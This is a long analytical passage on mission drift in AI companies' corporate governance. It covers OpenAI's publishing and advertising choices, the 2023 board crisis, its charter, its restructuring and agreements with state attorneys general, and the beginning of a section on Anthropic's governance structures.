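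*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) offers a way to look for drift that depends less on the mission's wording. It divides social enterprises into differentiated and integrated hybrids. Maretich explains in *How Social Enterprises Can Protect Mission and Deliver Profit* that the difference lies in who pays. In a differentiated hybrid, the paying customers and the beneficiaries are different people. For example, a café that funds a homeless shelter from its profits drifts if it spends them on opening more cafés. In an integrated hybrid, such as a microfinance lender, the customers are the beneficiaries. An integrated hybrid drifts when its product sells well but no longer reaches or helps the people it was meant for.

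### Publishing and advertising at OpenAI

In its early years OpenAI published most of its research. Its certificate of incorporation said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter. To open-source software is to release it for anyone to use and modify. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse. A year later it offered GPT-3 only as a service. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety.

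This could be defended as adaptation by arguing that openness was only ever a means of spreading AI's benefits, and that publishing a dangerous model may cause harm instead. OpenAI had already said in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. The argument fits GPT-2, which the company released in full once it had seen little misuse, better than it fits GPT-4. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, which is more useful to a rival company than to a criminal, and named competition as a reason. OpenAI could answer that it has to stay at the front of the field to influence how AGI turns out. That may be right, but the same argument would excuse nearly any decision that helped the company compete.

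The move away from publishing was therefore partly adaptation and partly commercial drift, in proportions that outsiders can't determine. It also led to decoupling. In early 2025 the certificate still contained a promise to seek openness, although OpenAI had kept its leading models closed for almost five years. Even this decoupling is hard to prove, because the promise is qualified by the words "when applicable", which don't specify when it applies. OpenAI moved partly back toward openness in August 2025, when it released two models that anyone could download and run, though its most capable models remained closed.

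Advertising is a different sort of case, because OpenAI's mission doesn't specify how the company should earn money. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, on its free and cheapest plans. Less than two years earlier, Altman had called advertising a last resort, but he had not committed to avoiding it. OpenAI argues that advertisements help pay for people who would otherwise have less access to AI. If so, they help the company reach "all of humanity".

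Ebrahim and colleagues' distinction between integrated and differentiated hybrids is more helpful here than the mission. A ChatGPT subscriber is both the customer and the beneficiary, as in an integrated hybrid. When a free user sees an advertisement, the user benefits and the advertiser pays, as in a differentiated hybrid. OpenAI then has a reason to favor the advertiser at the user's expense, for instance by prolonging conversations or softening criticism of a sponsor's product. Selling advertising space creates this temptation but is not itself commercial drift. It would clearly be drift if advertisements began to influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI has said they do not.

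### Dependence on whoever holds the resources

Both changes brought in money or protected a product that did, which fits an old explanation of drift. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* reports earlier findings that an organization can drift when it depends heavily on one provider of resources. Even if the provider demands nothing, managers who need its support will learn what it wants and plan accordingly.

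Grimes and colleagues propose that an organization is most likely to depart from its core business when its leaders have either very little freedom over resources or a great deal. Leaders with little freedom follow their funders, while leaders with a lot can afford undisciplined experiments. Their example of the latter is America Online, which used its record stock price to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. An organization between these extremes has enough money to ignore outsiders but too little to waste. The article is purely theoretical and doesn't test this proposition. OpenAI and Anthropic would be hard to classify under it because both hold ample cash but have promised suppliers far more than they hold.

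### Amoral drift

Dependence explains why managers might give way to investors who want profit, but not why a company would drift when most of its investors would prefer that it didn't. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes a mechanism by which this could happen and calls the result amoral drift.

In their example, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 in a way that causes $60 of pollution. The dirty method is worse for society, because $150 less $60 is only $90. Shareholders in the model care about harm to others, but usually less than about their own money. Each gives the harm a weight between 0 and 1, written as λ, and votes for the clean method if:

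clean profit > dirty profit − λ × harm

With these figures, shareholders vote for the clean method if 100 exceeds 150 − 60λ, which means λ is more than 5/6. If most of them care that much, the company stays clean and the market values it at $100.

A buyer who cares only about money then offers to buy the shares at a price that values the company at $120. The buyer will pay this whether or not the bid succeeds, and announces that if it gets more than half of the shares, it will force out the remaining holders at a price that values the company at $110. A shareholder who expects the bid to fail should sell at $120 and buy back at $100. One who expects it to succeed should also sell, since $120 is more than $110. The bid therefore succeeds, the company turns dirty, and the buyer makes $30.

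Shareholders' consciences don't prevent this, because they feel responsible only for outcomes that they might have changed. Here is a simple illustration. A buyer's dirtier strategy would add $1 to the value of each share and do $5 million of harm. A shareholder with one share gives the harm half weight, so it feels like a cost of $2.5 million. If the choice were theirs alone, they would refuse. But thousands of other people are also deciding whether to sell, and the chance that this one sale decides the outcome is, say, one in ten million. The felt cost is then:

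0.5 × $5,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.25

The shareholder accepts because they gain $1 and feel a cost of only 25 cents. They would refuse only if their chance of deciding the outcome were greater than one in 2.5 million. Everyone else can reason the same way, so together they produce an outcome that each would have rejected.

Hart and Zingales's model assumes less altruism, because shareholders weigh only the portion of the harm that matches their stake. If the company in the illustration had a million shares, that portion would be $5 per share. A shareholder who gave the harm half weight would count it as $2.50, which is still enough to turn down $1 if their vote were decisive. Multiplied by a one-in-ten-million chance of being decisive, the $2.50 becomes almost nothing.

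Managers can foresee this, so those who want to keep their jobs may adopt the dirty strategy before a buyer imposes it. No equivalent force pushes dirty companies to become clean. A wealthy idealist would have to pay $150 for a dirty company that would be worth $100 once cleaned up.

Hart and Zingales concede that American law has weakened the mechanism. Delaware's courts have made it difficult to force out remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Many companies can also use a poison pill, a defense that makes a hostile purchase prohibitively expensive, so a bidder in effect has to win a shareholder vote first. Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders vote as if their own vote might decide the outcome, and so take harm into account again. The remaining cause of drift is that many directors believe, mistakenly in their view, that the law obliges them to maximize the share price. Hart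 and Zingales (2022) later described a sharp rise in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, some of which may reduce a company's market value.

Hart and Zingales's discussion of competition bears on a common defense of AI companies. If a clean company and a dirty one sell the same product, and the dirty one has lower costs, the clean company loses the market and the harm happens anyway. The clean company's shareholders might do less damage by turning it dirty too. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it if you didn't, but they don't answer the question. Anthropic's case for having cautious companies among the leading developers depends on a similar comparison.

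### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic built defenses against shareholders but left themselves open to pressure from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers with a very large interest in future profits. An unhappy shareholder can sell, but a superstakeholder can also withhold something the company needs to operate. The paper focuses on this pressure rather than the threat of a takeover because, when each company was private, it had no scattered public shareholders to buy out.

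Salaried employees and suppliers awaiting payment would normally prefer a stable company to a daring one, because they lose if it fails and gain little if it does very well. Owning shares gives them a reason to favor riskier and more profitable strategies. Startups hand out shares anyway because they lack the cash to pay scarce experts what they could earn elsewhere, and banks are reluctant to lend it.

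The sums at OpenAI were large even before its recent growth. In February 2024, the investment firm Thrive Capital completed a deal to buy shares from employees at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft was an investor, a business partner and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power, and much of its investment was probably credits for its own cloud services. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

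Suppliers have since taken a larger financial stake in the industry, through Amazon's promise of funds to OpenAI and the investments that accompanied Anthropic's listing. A company with several suppliers depends less on any one of them, but they may all want the same thing.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. As directors of a nonprofit, they had no shareholders to answer to. Five days later, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats this episode as the main evidence for its theory, though it acknowledges that its account of the board's thinking is speculative.

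The directors connected the decision to the mission, and one of them later said that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", and that the nonprofit mission came first. During the crisis, employees wrote in an open letter that the board had told executives that allowing the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The literal wording of the mission supports this, because it concerns the benefits of AGI and not the survival of OpenAI. But the same letter accused the directors of lacking care for the mission. Both sides could appeal to the mission, and its wording did not settle which was right.

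The employees had a more effective argument. More than 700 of about 770 signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had assured all of them of jobs, unless the board resigned. If they had left, the directors would have kept legal control of an organization with almost no staff, and would have depended on Microsoft, the staff's new employer, for computing power. Investors were also backing out of a planned purchase of employees' shares, and some considered writing the value of their stakes down to zero. Employees who had been about to become rich could see that they were likely to lose the money. Microsoft, whose stock fell when news of the firing broke, took a central part in the negotiations for Altman's return.

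The rival explanation is that the board failed because it handled the dismissal badly. The board made a serious accusation without giving examples, told Microsoft only just before the public announcement, and named two interim chief executives within three days. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. OpenAI's new board commissioned the review and did not publish it in full, so it is not a neutral source, but there is little dispute that the directors acted hastily and explained little.

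Even *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* partly supports this explanation. It suggests the board may have misjudged its position because it was remote from the staff's daily work and from the company's reliance on Microsoft. If the directors had consulted more people, they would probably have discovered how little support they had, and might then have prepared a fuller explanation or waited.

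Poor process can explain why the board lost its employees' support, but not why it couldn't survive without that support. Boards often make unpopular decisions and explain them badly, and most survive because their employees can't all move together to a supplier that is ready to take them. The superstakeholder theory holds up well on this point but is weaker on motives. People may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, pressure from colleagues, fear for their jobs or a sincere belief that the board was endangering the mission. In principle, comparing employees with large and small stakes could test the financial explanation, but more than nine in ten signed, which leaves little difference to explain.

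The crisis is also better evidence of power than of drift. If the review is right, the board was not trying to stop an unsafe product, so its defeat did not lead to the release of one. But people from the technology industry and the top of government largely replaced the directors who had focused on safety, and the new directors know what happened to the last ones who dismissed the chief executive.

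### Remedies through pay and debt

If equity turns employees into superstakeholders, one remedy is to change its terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers performance share units, which are promises to deliver a variable number of shares after a set period, usually three years. Many corporations already tie executives' pay to goals such as cutting carbon emissions. An AI company could promise an employee 1,000 shares and deliver more if it met its safety goals or fewer if its systems caused accidents.

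Someone then has to decide whether the goals were met, and safety is hard to measure. The board usually sets executive pay, but a board that is itself drifting could choose easy goals or judge the results generously. The chapter favors an outside referee modeled on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The referee would still rely on reports from the people whose pay was at stake, and they would have a new reason to hide accidents.

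Timing is also a problem, because a three-year share award can penalize researchers for biased outputs or copyright violations, which tend to come to light quickly, but not for work that contributes to a disaster 15 years later. Delaying the shares for that long would cover more of the risk, but few recruits would accept those terms if a competitor offered to pay them sooner.

In a company growing as fast as OpenAI, a penalty also has to be severe to outweigh the gains from moving quickly. OpenAI's valuation rose by a factor of about 2.8 between the two employee share sales. If the share price rose in proportion, an employee who lost half of an award for a safety failure would still have ended up with shares worth 38% more than the full award had been worth a year earlier.

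The other remedies involve debt. A company that borrows can pay employees and suppliers in cash and give them less equity, so that fewer of them become superstakeholders. Lenders who will not press for profit themselves are hard to find, so scholars have proposed two instruments. With a corporate social responsibility bond, the company repays the loan only if it misses agreed social goals. Flexible low-yield paper, or FLY paper, is a cheap loan that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Drift would cost existing owners money, either because the company has to repay the bond or because new shares dilute their holdings.

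Suppose a company worth $100 billion has issued FLY paper that would convert into a tenth of its shares if it abandoned its mission. If abandoning the mission raised the company's value to $105 billion, the existing owners would keep 90% of that, or $94.5 billion, and be worse off. If it raised the value to $150 billion, they would keep $135 billion and be much better off. The instrument therefore deters slightly profitable drift, but it deters very profitable drift only if the conversion is large enough to offset the gain. The lenders may not object to the breach, because it would give them shares in a more valuable company.

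Both instruments also need a trigger that a court could apply. "Abandons the mission" would invite years of litigation if the mission is to benefit humanity. A bond contract would have to name specific acts, such as releasing a model that an outside evaluator had failed, and those terms would define the mission more clearly than the company's website does.

According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the main obstacle to bonds that offer lower returns for a social purpose is a shortage of willing lenders. Private companies can't sell these bonds to the general public, so they depend on institutions and wealthy individuals, only some of whom would be interested. Anthropic's listing has removed part of that obstacle, since a public company can offer bonds to ordinary savers. But charitable lenders are unlikely to cover more than a small fraction of Anthropic's spending commitments.

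All these remedies also depend on people who already care about the mission. An employee who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated can join a rival that pays in ordinary shares, and an investor who agrees can fund it. The chapter concludes that citizens who take the dangers seriously should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

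## How OpenAI's documents have stated its mission since 2015

OpenAI has stated its purpose in two certificates of incorporation, a public charter, a contract with investors, a series of tax returns and agreements with two state attorneys general. Anyone who wants to show that the company has drifted needs a fixed text like these to measure it against. Courts could enforce some of them directly, while others would at most be evidence of what OpenAI intended.

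### The founding certificate

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015. A nonprofit's certificate binds its directors, and the attorney general can go to court if they pursue some other purpose. OpenAI attached a copy to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's registry of charities. The certificate states that the nonprofit's specific purpose is to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial ...". It also states that the technology "will benefit the public" and that OpenAI will seek to open-source it "when applicable".

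The text mentions neither AGI nor safety. Its financial terms are much stricter. The nonprofit "is not organized for the private gain of any person", and if it closes, any assets left after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government for public use. It has no stockholders, and under the bylaws the serving directors elect and remove one another, so nobody outside the board has a vote.

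OpenAI described itself more fully to officials, in two statements that did not become part of the certificate. In the 2017 form, it gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said it wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans and capabilities openly. A year earlier, it had told the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that regularly sharing its research with the public was central to its mission, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

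OpenAI later rewrote the purpose clause. By April 2025 it included the words "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", according to *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives a longer version of the mission, which adds "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The department dated this mission to 2015, although that year's certificate contains nothing like it. Its description suggests that the amended clause mentions safety, which the ten-word mission on OpenAI's website does not. The open-source promise in the 2015 text may have been removed in the rewriting, although the *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift treated it as current in 2025.

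### The Charter and the promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which contains the ten-word mission, the definition of AGI and principles on sharing benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. The Charter is a policy statement, although lawyers often use "charter" to mean a certificate of incorporation. At the time, nobody outside the company had a clear right to enforce the Charter.

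The most unusual passage in OpenAI's charter has become known as the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". *Their principles*, a critical essay, quotes the passage in full. OpenAI said it would work out the specifics later, but that a typical trigger might be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" (Euronews, 2026).

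The two-year forecast is the closest the Charter comes to a test. A panel of forecasters could judge whether a particular rival had more than a 50% chance of building AGI by a given date. But the words "typical" and "might" make the forecast an example rather than a threshold, and the Charter doesn't say who would make it.

The phrase "before we do" causes more trouble. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 70% chance. The rival meets the better-than-even condition, but OpenAI is still more likely to build AGI first, so it could reasonably keep competing. If the figures were reversed, the promise would seem to apply, though no forecaster could reliably tell 60% from 70%. OpenAI's executives will usually have some grounds for thinking they are ahead. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026,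 according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If he is right, hardly any rival could come close to AGI before OpenAI does.

OpenAI would also have to judge whether a competitor was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and its own revenue would depend on the answer. The Charter defines neither term. "Stop competing" could mean ending the training of new models, withdrawing ChatGPT from sale, or both. "Start assisting" could mean lending a few engineers or handing over computing power that OpenAI has contracted to buy for hundreds of billions of dollars. An agreement between two leading companies not to compete might also draw scrutiny from antitrust regulators.

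OpenAI would find the promise hard to escape if it had publicly praised a rival's safety work and its own forecasters expected the rival to build AGI within two years and OpenAI to take much longer. In any closer case, OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had to keep the promise. The promise is still clearer than the mission, because it commits OpenAI to a specific action, even at a commercial loss.

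### The capped-profit agreement

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, the limited partnership OpenAI LP, which a limited liability company (LLC) later replaced. According to Not For Private Gain, the LLC's operating agreement, the contract in which owners set most of a company's rules, required it to advance the mission above all else. A notice to investors put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, and advised them to view their investment in the spirit of a donation.

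The agreement settled whether the mission outranks investors' returns, which the mission's wording leaves open. It also gave the Charter some legal force, since a court can enforce a contract. But only the nonprofit had much reason to ask a court to enforce the agreement, because investors would gain if the company put profit first. The nonprofit also managed the LLC directly, which gave it much stronger control than choosing the LLC's directors would have.

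### Microsoft and the definition of AGI

AGI became a contract term when Microsoft invested in 2019. Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's technology except AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes Altman telling a Senate committee in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The campaign points out that this left OpenAI free not to sell AGI at all if that would be best for humanity.

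The arrangement also gave both companies a financial interest in how the board interpreted the definition of AGI. Microsoft would have lost access to later models if the board had declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, and the word "most" in the definition was open to interpretation. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed on a test tied to about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to check than the Charter's definition, but a system could meet either test without meeting the other.

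In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Fortune reported at the time that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity and its claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

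The panel makes it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI as a bargaining tactic. But the nonprofit can also no longer keep AGI out of commercial use just by recognizing that it has arrived. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", since OpenAI had created its for-profit arm to pay for AGI that the nonprofit would govern. The nonprofit can now hold back an AGI system only through its general powers over safety decisions and the company's directors.

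### The tax filings

Most sizable American charities file a Form 990 with the IRS every year. The form asks for a brief description of the charity's mission, and an officer signs it under penalty of perjury. This description cannot change OpenAI's mission, which its certificate of incorporation sets. The forms are public, and OpenAI's show how it has summarized its purpose to the government over the years.

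| Tax year | Stated mission, in brief | Mentions safety? | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and help the world build safe AI | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that safely benefits humanity | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No | No |

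OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists Altman as the signatory and is dated November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring. When journalists noticed the new wording in early 2026, some reported that every earlier filing had mentioned safety. The wording for 2016, 2017 and 2023 supports that claim. For 2018 to 2022, the claim relies on the press's own comparisons, such as Fortune's year-by-year review (2026).

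Alnoor Ebrahim, the management scholar who distinguished integrated from differentiated hybrids, told Fortune that neither the Foundation's mission nor OpenAI Group's explicitly refers to safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

The mission sentence in the 2024 form wasn't new. OpenAI had published it in the 2018 Charter and had been using it in public for more than seven years. The form also still contains the phrase "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity" and lists OpenAI's safety research among its achievements. OpenAI may simply have replaced an old summary of its mission with the public one.

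The reply is right that the form is poor evidence that OpenAI abandoned safety in 2025. But Ebrahim's point about accountability concerns the words that directors have to follow, and would apply equally if those words dated from 2018. How strong the point is depends on the certificates and the agreements with the attorneys general.

OpenAI's removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" has attracted less attention than its removal of "safely", but it is more relevant to commercial drift. The phrase was true of the small research charity that first used it. It was barely true of the nonprofit in 2024, which had one employee and gave away $7.6 million, and plainly untrue of the enterprise that the nonprofit controlled, which was raising billions from investors. Removing the phrase ended a case of decoupling between OpenAI's stated mission and its conduct, but only the statement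 changed.

### The pressure to restructure

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the money would turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. Unlike shareholders' money, debt has to be repaid even if the company loses money, and OpenAI was spending far more than it earned. Its directors therefore faced a deadline, with a large financial penalty for missing it, before regulators had approved any plan.

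Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review the same month. In December OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business on its own. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. Musk was already suing to block a conversion, and former employees, charities and academics also objected.

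In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) accused its critics of "serious misconceptions" and described its restructuring as a move from one for-profit form to another under the same nonprofit. It still wanted to replace capped profits with ordinary stock, arguing that the caps had suited a time when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "a world of many great AGI companies".

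This argument is weaker than it sounds. If competition keeps investors' returns below the caps, the caps cost them nothing and OpenAI could leave them in place. The caps matter only if one company earns an enormous fortune, which is the case they were designed for. OpenAI's better argument was that the old structure was complex, which could deter even investors who never expected to reach a cap.

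Not For Private Gain objected that nominal control would not be enough. By default, a PBC's directors balance the mission against stockholders' interests, while the LLC's operating agreement had put the mission first. To keep that priority, OpenAI would have to write it into the new company's certificate of incorporation.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

The attorneys general secured part of that priority. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on October 27, and Delaware issued a parallel Statement of No Objection the next day. In the memorandum, OpenAI makes promises in return for California's agreement not to oppose the restructuring. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

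The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to have the same mission as the nonprofit, whose mission would stay as its certificate stated it "as of the Recapitalization", meaning the day of the restructuring. OpenAI Group can change its mission later if the nonprofit approves in writing, but the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents. The attorney general can't veto the change but would have time to go to court.

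California requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission, while the Delaware Department of Justice listed the use of those principles as a separate commitment. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

An attorney general could therefore argue that ignoring the Charter's stop-and-assist promise would breach the agreements. Not For Private Gain notes, however, that the promise is not in OpenAI Group's certificate and so does not legally bind the company in the way the certificate does. OpenAI could also reply that the promise's conditions had not been met, and their vagueness would help its case.

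The most important concession is that on safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must "consider only the Mission" and may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. In the hard case of a model with an unknown weapons risk, an ordinary PBC's directors could weigh the billions of dollars the company would lose by spending six months on further tests, but OpenAI Group's directors may not count that loss on stockholders' behalf.

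The directors would still have to decide whether releasing the model served the mission, and the mission's wording supports either answer. The rule excludes profit as a reason but doesn't rank speed against caution, and that is where Ebrahim's worry has real force. A director could even make an argument for revenue that is, at least in form, about the mission, by saying that OpenAI needs the money to stay at the front of the field and influence how AGI turns out.

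It is also uncertain how far the rule reaches. It doesn't expressly cover lobbying, an omission that Not For Private Gain criticizes, and it wouldn't normally cover decisions about prices or advertising either. On such matters, OpenAI Group's directors can balance the mission against returns, as the directors of any other PBC can. Neither agreement defines "safety and security issues" precisely, although California's text includes everything that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee does in that role.

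This committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes or halt a release, even when the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's policy. The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, through a separate contract. A board resolution of September 2024 sets out the committee's authority in more detail, but OpenAI had not published it by September 2026. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally requested delays to models.

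### The Foundation's stake and powers

OpenAI Group's certificate, filed on October 28, 2025, states the mission as the company's public benefit in Article III and also contains the safety rule. Its directors therefore have a legal duty to follow both, whereas the Charter applies to them only through the agreements.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to amend Article III, sell most of its assets or create other shares that can vote for directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N shares.

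The Foundation's power to remove directors is less exclusive than its power to appoint them. The Foundation can replace directors at any time, as OpenAI says, but stockholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, according to the Not For Private Gain campaign's reading of the certificate. The campaign fears that investors could use this power against directors who put the mission first.

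Such a vote would be difficult to win. At the closing, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If every share had one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, reaching two-thirds would require about 90% of the other shares, including Microsoft's. New share issues can make removal easier by diluting the Foundation's holding. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

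The 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity and the right to all profits above the investors' caps. Outsiders can't tell which arrangement is worth more because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps or how many shares the warrant would bring. The new stake is worth more in most ordinary scenarios, while the old rights would have been most valuable if AGI earned enormous profits.

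The warrant pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires average growth of nearly 17% a year. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this target could bias the Safety and Security Committee toward releasing models quickly, even though the committee is not allowed to consider stockholders' interests. The Foundation is a stockholder, so this rule requires its directors to ignore a gain to the charity they run.

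### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. As Foundation directors, those seven owed loyalty to its mission and public beneficiaries, but on OpenAI Group's board they had to balance the mission against investors' returns, except on safety and security matters.

OpenAI says the overlap between the Foundation's board and OpenAI Group's board avoids fragmented governance and helps the mission and commercial success "advance together". After the crisis of November 2023, when a board remote from the business lost the support of nearly all the company's employees, OpenAI had some reason to want directors who knew both sides. But shared directors are less likely to discipline the company, because the Foundation's strongest power is to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, and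 most of the Foundation's directors would be dismissing themselves or their colleagues.

The attorneys general tried to limit the problem with two requirements. Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties, which OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. By late October 2026, the Foundation also had to have a second director, besides Kolter, who was not on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined both boards. Each also runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

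On September 9 the Foundation announced that it had appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). From 2017 to 2021 Christiano worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training models on people's feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems' aims in line with human interests, and later advised the US government.

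Christiano (2026) is much more pessimistic about the risks than OpenAI's usual public statements. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that there was "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behavior they can verify.

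With Christiano's arrival, the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Delaware required two Foundation directors who did not sit on the Group's board, and Kolter and Christiano meet that condition. California's memorandum is less clear because it calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter (NFP being the nonprofit). If "current" means already serving when OpenAI signed in October 2025, Christiano would not count. The word could equally mean serving at the deadline, which fits the condition's purpose of having more directors who serve only the Foundation.

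His appointment adds expertise and independence to the committee that can stop a release, but directors with two roles still control the Foundation's board by a large majority.

### The principles of 2026

OpenAI kept its ten-word mission in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation still had it at the top of its website in October. But in April the company published a new statement of principles that many readers took as a replacement for the Charter.

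In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described a future of widespread prosperity and greater individual freedom, and stressed that it was not guaranteed. Euronews found less emphasis on AGI in the text than in the Charter. It connected this change with a recent post on Altman's personal blog, in which he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things" and that the answer was to share the technology widely. Euronews also reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, and *Their principles* declared the promise to do so "gone".

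The new principles omit OpenAI's promise to give way to a competitor, but OpenAI did not withdraw it. In September 2026 the Charter was still on the company's website with the stop-and-assist passage intact, according to Not For Private Gain. The campaign found little public sign of how OpenAI now regards the promise and asked the company to explain how it would carry it out.

If the two texts conflict, the Charter has the better legal claim, because the agreements with the attorneys general name it and predate the new principles. That claim has a weakness, though, because California's memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address without reproducing the text. The memorandum also does not list amending the Charter among the changes that require either 21 days' notice or the Foundation's written approval. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI promised to keep the Charter as it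 stood in October 2025, but the memorandum does not include that promise explicitly.

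## How Anthropic's charter, trust and share classes carry its mission

Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter before he left to co-found Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. To give its own mission force, Anthropic relies instead on its certificate of incorporation, a trust that elects directors and an unusual division of votes among its stockholders. Anthropic was a for-profit company from the start, so it had no restructuring for an attorney general to approve and never had to negotiate over its mission as OpenAI did.

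The public benefit named in Anthropic's 2021 certificate was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found the wording in copies that Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' commitments, had obtained from Delaware. Later versions refer to the long-term benefit of humanity instead. The change made the purpose a little harder to test, because people could argue about whether AI had improved culture, but a long-term benefit can always lie further ahead. It isn't commercial drift, since it doesn't favor investors.

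Anthropic's website gives its mission as a safe transition through transformative AI, which a company could serve without building any AI. The certificate is narrower, because it commits Anthropic to "develop and maintain" advanced AI. Its only limit is the word "responsibly", which doesn't settle the hard case of the model with an unknown weapons risk any more than Google DeepMind's mission does.

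In the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic called developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit its "Company Purpose". *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, in the L.A. Times, counts 42 uses of the term. The repetition adds no legal force, because the directors' duty to pursue the purpose comes from the certificate of incorporation and Delaware's law on public benefit corporations. The prospectus is a disclosure to investors, who may sue if it misleads them.

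### Anthropic's warnings to investors

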